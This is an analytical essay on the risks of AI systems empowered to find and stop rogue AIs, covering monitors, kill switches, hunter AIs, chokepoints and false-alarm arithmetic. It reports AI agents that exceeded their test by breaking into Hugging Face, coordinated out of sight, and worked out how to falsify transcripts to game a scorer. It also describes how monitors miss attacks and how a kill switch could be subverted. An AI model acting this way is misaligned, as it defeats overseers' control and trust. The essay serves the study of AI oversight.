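# The dangers of giving AI systems the power to suppress rogue AIs

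## What an AI enforcer is and why people want one

An AI enforcer is an AI system with the authority and technical means to find other AI systems and stop them. For years the idea appeared in essays about machines far more capable than any that existed. In 2026 companies began to build and sell software that does part of this job. It monitors AI agents, which are AI models connected to files, accounts and tools so that they can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. It can also cut off an agent that misbehaves. Only some of this software leaves that decision to a person.

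An AI enforcer targets rogue AIs, which are AI systems acting outside the control of the people responsible for them and in ways those people did not intend. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* uses a looser definition, under which a system needs to meet only one of these conditions. Under the stricter definition, a thief's agent that empties bank accounts on his orders is a dangerous criminal tool but not a rogue AI, because it does what he intended and he can call it off. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is a defective product rather than a rogue AI if its operator can switch it off at any moment. The definition does not require malice or awareness, which matters for a dispute discussed below.

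Suppression means stopping an AI system by blocking an action, cutting its access, quarantining it, shutting it down or deleting it. Enforcers differ mostly in which of these steps their owners let them take, and where.

### Four levels of authority

The least powerful systems only raise an alarm. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, expanded a monitor of this kind in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of the text it produces) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which alert staff to likely violations. Axios reported that responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Such a system is only partly an enforcer, since people still do the stopping. It can also miss many attacks.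 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran its own monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Twenty of the attacks escaped it in all ten runs, and it reliably caught only eight.

At the next level, the system blocks actions on its operator's own machines. OpenAI announced one, Control Room, in November 2026. Every research job receives an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before answering a request from that job. Once the job's permission is revoked, the models stop answering it. The job's own program may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, but it gets no further output, so the stop does not depend on each researcher's code working properly. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the halt takes effect within 35 seconds of the decision, and that model output also stops if Control Room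 itself fails. An engineer can order the stop. In severe cases, a monitoring model can also order it without waiting for a human, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*. That makes Control Room a complete enforcer, though only on OpenAI's own machines. No outside body has published a check of the 35-second figure, and OpenAI has not released a count of false alerts.

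On a shared platform, an enforcer may quarantine agents that belong to somebody else, so it is less clear who has the authority to order a shutdown. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The tool then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A person gives the order in MuleSoft's system, but the chipmaker Nvidia has announced a platform that monitors agents and may quarantine them. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer shuts down AI that is built into business software, and warns that a shutdown could disrupt critical services.

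At the top level, an enforcer hunts rogue AIs on machines that belong to others. To survive, a rogue AI could copy itself to every server within reach, as Vox explained, and then no single operator could switch it off. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, examines a hunter/killer AI as one possible response. This enforcer would spread through networks to find a rogue AI and remove it from the machines it occupies.

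The dangers grow with the level, mainly because mistakes affect people further removed from whoever made them. A false alarm wastes half an hour of a responder's time. A wrongful block stops one of OpenAI's own experiments, which it can restart. A wrongful quarantine takes down the service of a customer who may have had no say in the matter. A hunter can damage the computers of people who have never heard of it. It also needs much the same break-in skills as the system it chases, so anyone who steals or misdirects it can use it as a weapon. Most of what companies run today sits on the lower levels, but the arguments for enforcers predate these products and extend to the highest level.

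### The AI Nanny and the gap in regulation

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described an early and very ambitious version in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. He imagined a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance systems and in command of a vast number of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to approach the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence runs far ahead of human intelligence. He wanted it to have strong inhibitions against rewriting its own goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent successor. Goertzel (2012) developed the proposal in a research article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, where he also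 considered a version that would stay in control and prevent the Singularity permanently.

His argument had five premises. First, halting the advance of technology is impractical. Second, as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill. Third, people become less and less able to monitor events and prevent disasters. Fourth, a Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. The fifth premise is a value judgement that holding back technology permanently or for a very long time would be undesirable, so the Nanny must be temporary.

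Goertzel had already made much of the present case for enforcers. He thought regulators were too slow and too unsophisticated to keep up, and he expected that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity and continue. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, generalized the second point by distinguishing local solutions from global ones. A local solution makes one AI system safe but does nothing about a dangerous system that someone else builds elsewhere. Dealing with that system requires a global solution, such as a ban, a single dominant AI, or a net of many AIs that act as "AI police" and keep any rogue among them from taking over. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since made a related argument for defensive AIs.

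Recent legislation shows the gap well enough. In July 2026 Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, two members of the US Congress, proposed a law called the AI Kill Switch Act. Under it, as IT Brew reported, companies that build the most capable models would have to keep a working means of shutting them down. Suppose it passes and every American laboratory complies. A laboratory abroad would still have no such duty, and a thief who runs a stolen copy of a model would hardly install the switch. Law can narrow this gap through treaties and export controls, but Turchin and his co-authors thought that a global ban would need something close to a world government to enforce it. An enforcer appeals to people who doubt that such a government will arrive in time. (Goertzel admitted that his Nanny would need one too, "sort of", or else a single party bold enough to install it without asking.)

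Another argument for an AI enforcer is that if a rogue AI is more capable than any human defender, the defenders may need equally capable help. When critics asked Goertzel how the Nanny would recognise a rival technology smarter than itself, he answered that it would catch the project early because it would be far more intelligent than the people building the rival. He compared it to a bright person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. This is a reasonable answer, but it is less reassuring about the Nanny itself, which would also be far more intelligent than the people who would have to supervise it.

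The sharpest early criticism came from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI. As GreaterWrong summarises it, programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that reliably serves human values. Building a Nanny first would then save little or no work. Goertzel had a reply to an objection of this type. He argued that the really thorny problem is keeping an AI's goals intact while it repeatedly redesigns itself, which the Nanny would not do. That addresses the stability of the goals, but someone would still have to specify the right ones. Goertzel called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He proposed that the Nanny be open to human suggestions that it had misread its instructions, and conceded that it might misread that instruction as well. His case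 therefore rested on the Nanny being better than the alternatives, and in 2011 nobody had a real incident by which to judge how bad those were.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some of its models' safeguards to measure how well they could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents had been leaving one another notes in a shared software store since May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents found another way out to the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they got into Hugging Face's systems by using login credentials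 they had found online and exploiting flaws in those systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on July 19, connected the two events on July 20 and went public on July 21. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

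These dates are the best available argument for speed. The attackers finished the decisive part in half a day, but their own developer took more than a week to find out. A later incident separates the human delay from the machine's more clearly. In September another OpenAI agent, still in training, got past the company's network filter to question an outside chatbot. Clubic reported that staff received an alert within 15 minutes but then took two and a half hours to stop the run. People also struggle with the volume of material. The METR investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. If people need help to read the record of an attack afterwards, they will not be able to read it unaided during the attack.

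The alert of June 27 complicates this. Two weeks before the break-in, people had evidence that agents were using a message board and probing the network, and they let the test continue, so the problem that day was not slow reactions. An enforcer with the authority to stop the run on its own might have prevented what followed, but so might a standing instruction to staff to stop any such run first and investigate afterward. OpenAI has adopted something of both, with the 30-minute rule for responders and a stated goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

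In *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, Bomey and Sabin (2026) summed up the view of executives and researchers in the wider industry at the end of September: "More AI is the surest solution." Days earlier, their outlet had revealed that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic incidents. One executive compared guarding a capable model to keeping a teenager in at night. A parent can forbid leaving through the doors, garage or windows, but won't think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. On this view, an AI is more likely to anticipate such an escape. Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model to assess the attack after the safeguards on American models got in its way.

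Many of the people who give this answer also sell the products it calls for. One analyst whom Bomey and Sabin quote observed that running security agents alongside ordinary agents creates a new computing workload. Nvidia sells the chips for that workload, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was among the most vocal that week. The answer may still be right, but it concerns help with several jobs, such as finding flaws, writing guardrails and investigating incidents, and most of these require no power to suppress anything.

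The products released that autumn have the same ambiguity. In November the security company CrowdStrike released an "AI Kill Switch" that lets a customer's staff terminate an agent, keep it from restarting and cut its network access. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easy and the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". This is a criticism of kill switches, but it is also why their makers will be tempted to let an AI operate them. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* carried a more traditional proposal the same month, that organisations should hold "stand-down drills" and give agents no access to their systems until the agents, working as a team, have shown that they stop when told.

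### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the whole discussion starts from the wrong story. In an interview the institute published, she blamed the break-in on OpenAI's "lack of responsibility" and its neglect of basic engineering. She argued that talk of machines with autonomy or intent lets the company absolve itself while advertising its models as unstoppable. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) likewise dismisses "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

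The facts give this objection considerable support. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent. It then gave some of its agents tasks that were impossible because of an unnoticed defect in the test, and scored them on success. The agents kept trying, as they had been trained to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, from the company's own account, that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

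Still, this was not an ordinary malfunction. METR's investigators found agents that acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway. They also found agents that expected the scorer to check their transcripts and were working out how to falsify them, which a faulty program does not usually do. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or society want from it) as of security. That conclusion may suit OpenAI, as Khlaaf would probably point out, but the evidence of concealment comes from outside investigators whom the company did not pay.

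The term "rogue AI", as defined above, describes what the software did. People are always responsible for such an AI, and using the term doesn't excuse any of them, just as the owner of a dog that slips its lead still pays for the damage.

Khlaaf's objection is stronger when applied to the remedy. If sound isolation would have contained the agents, as she believes, then an enforcer is a costly and risky substitute for it. OpenAI has partly adopted isolation. After the September incident it paused training of its most capable models, and when it resumed on October 1 it had cut them off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. But isolation works only if developers implement it, and the case for the more powerful enforcers has always rested on the need to contain systems whose developers don't.

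## The powers an enforcer needs, and why they conflict with control

To stop a rogue AI whose developer has failed to contain it, an enforcer must work on other people's machines, against an opponent that may fight back. Vermeer's RAND paper sets out what that would take, but only for an extreme case in which a rogue AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and the continuity of the US government. It covers only responses that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an earlier RAND exercise on a similar crisis, in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

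The other options Vermeer examines are drastic. One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics a rogue AI runs on. He roughly estimates that hitting a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations, which other nuclear powers could easily mistake for a first strike. Another is to shut down the internet. That would disrupt banking, traffic control and emergency services, and at best it would stop the rogue AI from spreading without removing it from the machines it already occupies. Software that deleted the rogue AI and left everything else running would be far more precise. Vermeer judges AI tools more likely to work than the alternatives, though he also calls them highly speculative.

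### What a hunter/killer AI needs

Vermeer gives three minimum requirements for a hunter/killer AI:

- advanced offensive cyber capability, so that it can get into new systems, stay there and run its own processes;
- enough strength to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts and has substantial computing resources;
- lasting human control, or else effective alignment with human interests.

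He treats the offensive skills as attainable, because if a rogue AI can already break into computers around the world, somebody has shown how to build an AI with those skills. But he thinks strength and control may be mutually exclusive in one system. A hunter without the rogue AI's independence might be unable to compete with "a less constrained adversary".

Human control can weaken the hunter. Suppose every copy of a rogue AI makes one new copy an hour. The hunter can remove any copy in a second, but a team of people must approve each removal and can handle 60 an hour. As long as there are fewer than 60 copies, the hunter removes them faster than they multiply. With 100 copies, the rogue AI adds 100 in the next hour and loses 60, and the number of copies keeps growing after that, however good the hunter is. The team could avoid this limit by approving a type of target once instead of every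 removal. But then nobody would be checking whether the description of the target was right, even by the ten-thousandth machine.

Other restrictions also weaken the hunter. If it must stay off the computers of hospitals or foreign governments, the rogue AI can take refuge there. If it may not rewrite its own code, the rogue AI can learn its fixed pattern and evade it. Vermeer considers pairing the hunter with a separate guardrail AI to keep it in check, but expects the same problem, because the guardrail might restrain the hunter so much that it loses.

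His third requirement asks for control *or* alignment, so an aligned hunter could meet it without being controlled. It could have all the independence it needed, since it would use that independence as people wished. However, its makers would first need a method for building powerful AI safely, which is the same problem Muehlhauser and Salamon saw in Goertzel's Nanny. The hunter might still be useful after that, because a thief or a careless laboratory could go on building systems without the safe method. But most people want the hunter as a stopgap while researchers are still looking for that method, and it could not serve that purpose.

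Vermeer's own counterpoint is that a hunter AI could have whole data centres to run on, while a fugitive AI would have to gather computing power from scattered devices and get past their defences. That advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, provided that an AI's capability in practice depends on its computing power.

More computing power can plausibly compensate for an enforcer that is less inventive than the rogue AI it is hunting. Some of the work, such as searching software for flaws or reading the records of a million machines, goes faster with more hardware. But extra hardware doesn't shorten the time the enforcer spends waiting for a person to approve a removal.

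The counterpoint also assumes that the rogue AI is short of resources. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had ample resources because OpenAI's models answered their requests throughout, so OpenAI could have stopped them without a hunter by refusing those requests. The hard case is a rogue AI with ample hardware whose owner cannot or will not cut it off, and the hunter has less of an advantage in that case.

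### Digital vermin and their off switch

Vermeer's other AI tool would try to deprive the rogue AI of computing power instead of deleting it. He adapts the idea of "digital vermin" from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, who imagined digital organisms that evolved inside a simulation and then "went feral" on real computers. Vermeer considers deliberately releasing such organisms to copy themselves onto machines wherever the rogue AI had spread and use up the processing power on pointless calculations. They would behave like the programs criminals already use to secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but without producing any coins.

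The vermin would need the same break-in skills as a hunter, and would have to modify themselves to colonise unfamiliar systems. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, so that people could halt or remove them after the crisis. Vermeer is prepared to do without one, because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

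A kill switch is a command that every copy of the vermin obeys, so a rogue AI that shares a machine with one copy can take it apart, work out the command and send it to all the others. Engineers could make this harder by having the vermin obey only messages signed with a secret cryptographic key, which nobody can work out from a captured copy. The rogue AI would then have to steal the key from the people who hold it.

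Signing does not help with a second weakness, which is that the vermin can evolve. Among millions of self-modifying copies, some will change in ways that break the switch. When people use it, the intact copies will stop and the broken ones will keep multiplying, much as a pesticide leaves behind the insects that resist it. Each use of the switch makes the next one less effective. Most of the machines the survivors occupied would belong to people who had no part in the decision to release the vermin.

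Vermeer calls both the vermin and the hunter "tool AI", meaning narrow models whose agency has been removed or restricted. Neither fits that description well, because the vermin rewrite themselves and spread without instructions, and the hunter may need as much independence as its opponent. Other proposals that call an enforcer "just a tool" may also understate its independence.

### Is a strong enough enforcer always as dangerous as its target?

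These requirements suggest a general argument against powerful enforcers. An enforcer must be at least as capable as the strongest rogue AI to defeat it, so it can do at least as much harm if it fails. Building the enforcer therefore replaces one danger with another at least as great.

The argument is close to right for an AI that autonomously hunts rogue AIs on other people's machines, and may even be too mild. Such an AI has the skills of a rogue AI, and it starts with things a rogue AI would have to steal: data centres, official permission, and defenders with orders to let it through. If it stopped obeying its restrictions, it would still have the computing power meant to make up for them.

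Data centre owners can cut the power to a hunter. A hunter that does its computation in one place and only sends out instructions would then lose most of its capability at once, which is a good reason to build any hunter that way. But this safeguard works only as long as the hunter cannot carry what it needs onto the machines it enters, and Vermeer's first requirement is that it can establish itself there and run its own processes. Designers would have to give up some of that ability if cutting the power is to remain an effective way to stop it.

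The argument weakens when the enforcer is narrow, because a system can be very good at one task and incapable of others. A program that only recognises and deletes the files of one particular rogue AI may defeat a system that can outthink its makers. Antivirus software works like this. If such a program fails, it may do serious harm by deleting the wrong files on many computers, but it will not make plans or resist removal. An adaptive rogue AI can disguise its files, however, so narrow tools are most useful early on, or against systems that are not trying to hide.

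The argument also weakens when an enforcer's strength comes from its position. A guard at the only bridge across a river need not be faster or cleverer than the people who want to cross. Similarly, whoever controls a building's electricity supply can stop any AI that runs only inside it. If such an enforcer fails, it may block what it should allow or allow what it should block, but it has no means of pursuing an AI elsewhere. Vermeer deliberately excluded localised measures of this type, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centres, from his study. His pessimism about existing tools applies to a rogue AI that has already escaped such measures.

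### Enforcement at a chokepoint

Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced on September 28, 2026, is an example of chokepoint enforcement inside a data centre. It relies on an AI agent having two parts, a model and an ordinary program. The program sends the model a description of the situation, gets back the next step, carries it out and reports the result. The two parts often run on different hardware, so anyone who controls the connection between them can halt the agent without breaking into its machine, as OpenAI does with Control Room.

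Nvidia (2026) compares the design to a web browser. The company says the internet became safer when browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages and isolated each page from the rest of the computer. The comparison is useful because a browser does not need to be more sophisticated than the code it isolates.

OpenShell, the software half of the platform, places each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell*, those limits still apply when the agent writes and runs new code. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests and blocks any that the operator has not permitted. It can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. It also keeps the real passwords and keys outside the sandbox and adds them to a request only after approving it. The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’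 a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may open a particular folder to fetch an invoice but cannot reach unrelated systems.

Another component, the policy prover, uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within the boundaries the operator meant to set. It either proves that they do or finds a specific action that would cross a boundary. This is a stronger guarantee than testing can give, but it covers only the permissions the prover models, and it doesn't rule out a bug in the software that enforces the policy.

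Sentry, the hardware half, is there in case an agent escapes its sandbox anyway. It runs on BlueField-4, a separate chip that handles a server's network traffic. In the design Nvidia (2026) describes, agents run on one processor and can reach the model only through BlueField-4. Sentry inspects the traffic between agent and model, so it does not depend on the agent to report its own behaviour. It also checks the memory of the environment where the agent runs for signs of tampering or misbehaviour. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* adds that operators can use specialised AI models to spot departures from expected behaviour. When Sentry finds a violation, it can block the agent's access, cut its communications or quarantine it.

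Nvidia says that Sentry takes milliseconds to act when an agent tries to cross a boundary. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted that the company had given few details of what the claim meant. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how many harmful actions Sentry recognises. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether the system can reliably detect all unwanted activity, since that depends on the operator's rules and the monitoring models as well as the chip.

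Sentry cannot reach some agents. It is an optional part of the platform, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and it needs supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). HotHardware reported that it was available only on Nvidia's own servers at launch, and that OpenAI, Google and Meta were not on the list of more than 100 partners. OpenShell can run on other companies' processors, but somebody has to install it.

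An agent might also find a second path to a model, as an OpenAI agent did in September when it reached an outside chatbot. Nvidia says that BlueField-4 controls all network traffic to and from each computing node in its Vera Rubin systems, which should close that route if the operator's rules are sound. The problem is more basic if a rogue AI has stolen a copy of its own model. It can then run the program and the model together on any sufficiently powerful machine, leaving no connection between them for Sentry to watch.

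Nobody has built a comparable chokepoint outside the data centre, and building one for the internet would be hard. Vermeer cites more than 1,500 exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, in addition to satellites and private lines. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes. Chokepoint enforcement thus avoids much of the conflict between strength and control, but only because it leaves out rogue AIs that have spread beyond the data centre, the case for which Vermeer wanted a hunter.

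It can also miss harm that stays within the permitted limits. An agent allowed to send emails can send a fraudulent one. The Indian Express noted that the platform does not by itself keep a model from making mistakes or behaving deceptively.

### Making do with less power

Defenders can harden their systems so that a rogue AI has less to take, instead of making the enforcer stronger. Hardening means fixing security flaws, replacing exposed passwords, dividing networks so that one break-in does not expose everything, and keeping backups offline. Fewer flaws and exposed passwords would have made the break-in at Hugging Face harder, whatever the agents were trying to achieve.

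*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out an important advantage of this approach: defences that stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect against one that obeys a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. An enforcer that looked only for rogue AIs would miss such a system, because it is doing what its owner wants. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour resilience on wider grounds in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work), rather than racing towards it or restricting progress.

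Hardening is difficult, as the essay's title indicates. Defenders must protect an enormous number of systems, including old equipment that nobody maintains, while a rogue AI needs only enough weak ones to survive. Hardening also leaves the rogue AI running, but even imperfect hardening can help. In the earlier example, where people could approve 60 removals an hour, suppose that better security slowed each copy of the rogue AI from making one new copy an hour to making one every ten hours. The same team could then keep up with almost 600 copies instead of 60, without giving the hunter any more independence.

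The two approaches conflict somewhat, however, because a hunter enters computers through security flaws, as the rogue AI does, and every flaw that a software company fixes shuts out both. A government relying on a hunter would have a reason to keep some flaws secret and unrepaired, leaving everyone who uses the software exposed in the meantime. The rogue AI might also fix flaws itself. Vermeer notes that his digital vermin could get into machines under the rogue AI's control only if the AI had not already protected them against intrusion.

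Another proposal keeps the enforcer's intelligence but takes away its goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this design "Scientist AI". One part of the system would form theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, with a measure of uncertainty for each answer. Used as a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that another AI agent's proposed action would cause harm. If the probability exceeded a limit that people had set, ordinary software would block the action.

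This design is attractive because it weakens the link between strength and independence. A hunter becomes harder to control as it improves, because its job is to act freely in hostile territory. Improving a guardrail makes its predictions more accurate, but it still does nothing until someone asks it a question, and the power to act stays in a simple program that people can read and switch off.

Limiting the risk of each action separately is not enough. Suppose a guardrail allows any action with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm. If an agent takes 1,000 independent actions at that limit, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The guardrail would have to assess whole plans or keep a running total of the risk. That is feasible for an honest agent with a clear plan, but harder if a capable agent spreads a harmful project over many steps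 that look innocent.

It is also uncertain whether developers can make a system extremely good at prediction and be sure that it has acquired no goals. If they can't, the guardrail may mislead the people who rely on it. Even a guardrail that worked perfectly would protect only against agents whose operators had connected them to it. Vermeer therefore lists Scientist AI among the ways to keep an AI from going rogue, not among the tools for use afterwards. The people who run the guardrail would also have to choose the limit, and a limit low enough to catch a well-disguised attack would stop a good deal of legitimate work.

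## Telling rogue from legitimate systems, and stopping the wrong ones

Guardrails, chokepoints and hunters all depend on picking the right target. Whether a system is rogue depends on control and intention, but an enforcer usually cannot observe either directly and must infer them from records of behaviour.

### What an enforcer can observe

An enforcer monitoring the network can record which servers an agent contacts, how often and how fast. If it can also monitor the machine itself, it can record the agent's commands, the files it opens and the passwords it uses. A developer monitoring its own model can read the agent's written reasoning as well. These records may not include the owner's instructions. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, list questions that anyone trying to detect hostile agents must answer,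 including whether an agent is within its authorised boundaries and on whose authority it acts. They consider it an unsolved problem to tell whether people still control a highly autonomous agent.

Suppose an agent tries and fails to log in to a hospital's server hundreds of times. It could be a rogue AI, a criminal's agent following orders, or an agent run by a security firm that the hospital hired to look for weak passwords. It could also be the hospital's own agent, retrying an old password because nobody updated its settings when the password changed. The server's log could look the same in all four cases, but in the last two, deleting the agent would harm the hospital that the enforcer is supposed to protect.

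The Hugging Face break-in had some of this ambiguity. The agents had been assigned to exploit security flaws in a test called ExploitGym, and they went on to do the same to Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, adds that every destructive command the agents sent to a cloud service carried a setting that makes the service simulate the action without performing it. An enforcer looking for damage would have found none from those commands, while one looking for attempted damage would have flagged them along with the engineers who use the same setting to check a command before running it.

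The apparent source of an attack can also be misleading. The agents launched part of their attack from a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left unsecured and open to the internet. Cutting off that service would have hindered the attack, but its owner was not the attacker.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two standard ways for security software to detect intruders. Signature detection compares activity with patterns from known attacks, so it tends to miss new ones. Anomaly detection flags activity that is unusual for a particular user or machine. It can catch new attacks, but an attacker may gradually train it to treat his activity as normal.

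Both methods work less well on AI agents. In 2025 Google documented malware that asks a language model to rewrite its entire code every hour, which soon makes a stored pattern useless. Legitimate agents also behave unusually, because people keep giving them new jobs. An attacker can also divide the work among several models so that no single provider sees all of it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which malicious coding tasks succeeded 43 percent of the time when researchers split them between two models, compared with 3 percent when they used the models separately.

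One partial remedy is to give agents identifiers that a server can verify cryptographically, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. The hospital's server could then recognise the security firm's agent. But an identifier only establishes who operates an agent, and a rogue AI may have a respectable operator, as it did in July, when an identifier would have correctly shown that the operator was OpenAI.

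### How safeguards shut out Hugging Face's defenders

Hugging Face urgently needed AI that could tell a defender from an attacker. Language models sorting its security alerts had helped detect an intrusion, and its staff then wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff first sent the material to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours a job that would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

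Accounts differ on which American models were involved. Forlini, drawing on Hugging Face's later technical report, names Anthropic's Opus and Fable, while Bomey and Sabin name its Mythos model. The technical report is closer to the events.

The providers had a reason for their caution. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, attackers in other recent breaches had tricked models into treating an attack as legitimate defence work. A safeguard that let through anyone who claimed to be investigating an incident would stop very few criminals. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

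Milner and Weinberger, in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have*, argue that whether a command is attack or defence often depends not on the command itself but on who gives it, which system that person controls and with what authority. They work for a security company, but the point holds regardless of what they sell. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its "trusted access" programme. Such programmes help defenders who enrol before an attack, but they also make a trusted defender's account more valuable to steal.

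The blocked requests delayed Hugging Face and led it to change supplier. An enforcer with the power to quarantine agents on the same evidence might have shut down the investigation in the middle of the emergency, because the agents analysing the log were handling thousands of attack commands. Such errors would mostly affect defenders, security testers and researchers, whose work looks most like an attack.

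### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can raise mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1 percent chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook the base rate, the share of the population that has the disease.

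The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Suppose an enforcer monitors 1,000,000 agents, of which 10 are rogue. Its detector flags 99 percent of the rogue agents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the legitimate ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged agent is rogue, by dividing the share of all agents that are both rogue and flagged by the share that are flagged at all:

P(rogue | flagged) = P(rogue) × P(flagged | rogue) ÷ [P(rogue) × P(flagged | rogue) + P(legitimate) × P(flagged | legitimate)]

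With these numbers, that is (0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001), or about 0.0098. The detector flags about 10 rogue agents and 1,000 legitimate ones, so about 1 percent of the enforcer's targets are rogue.

| Change to the example | Rogue agents flagged | Legitimate agents flagged | Share of targets that are rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Detector catches every rogue agent | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
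| Detector catches only half of them | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.001% of legitimate agents | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 agents are rogue instead of 10 | 990 | 999 | 50% |

Catching the last few rogue agents barely changes the share of alarms that are real, because the thousand false alarms remain. Axelsson found the same problem in computer networks. He imagined a small network with a million log entries and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten entries. If a detector caught every intrusion but wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless entries, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2 percent would be real. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log entries and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

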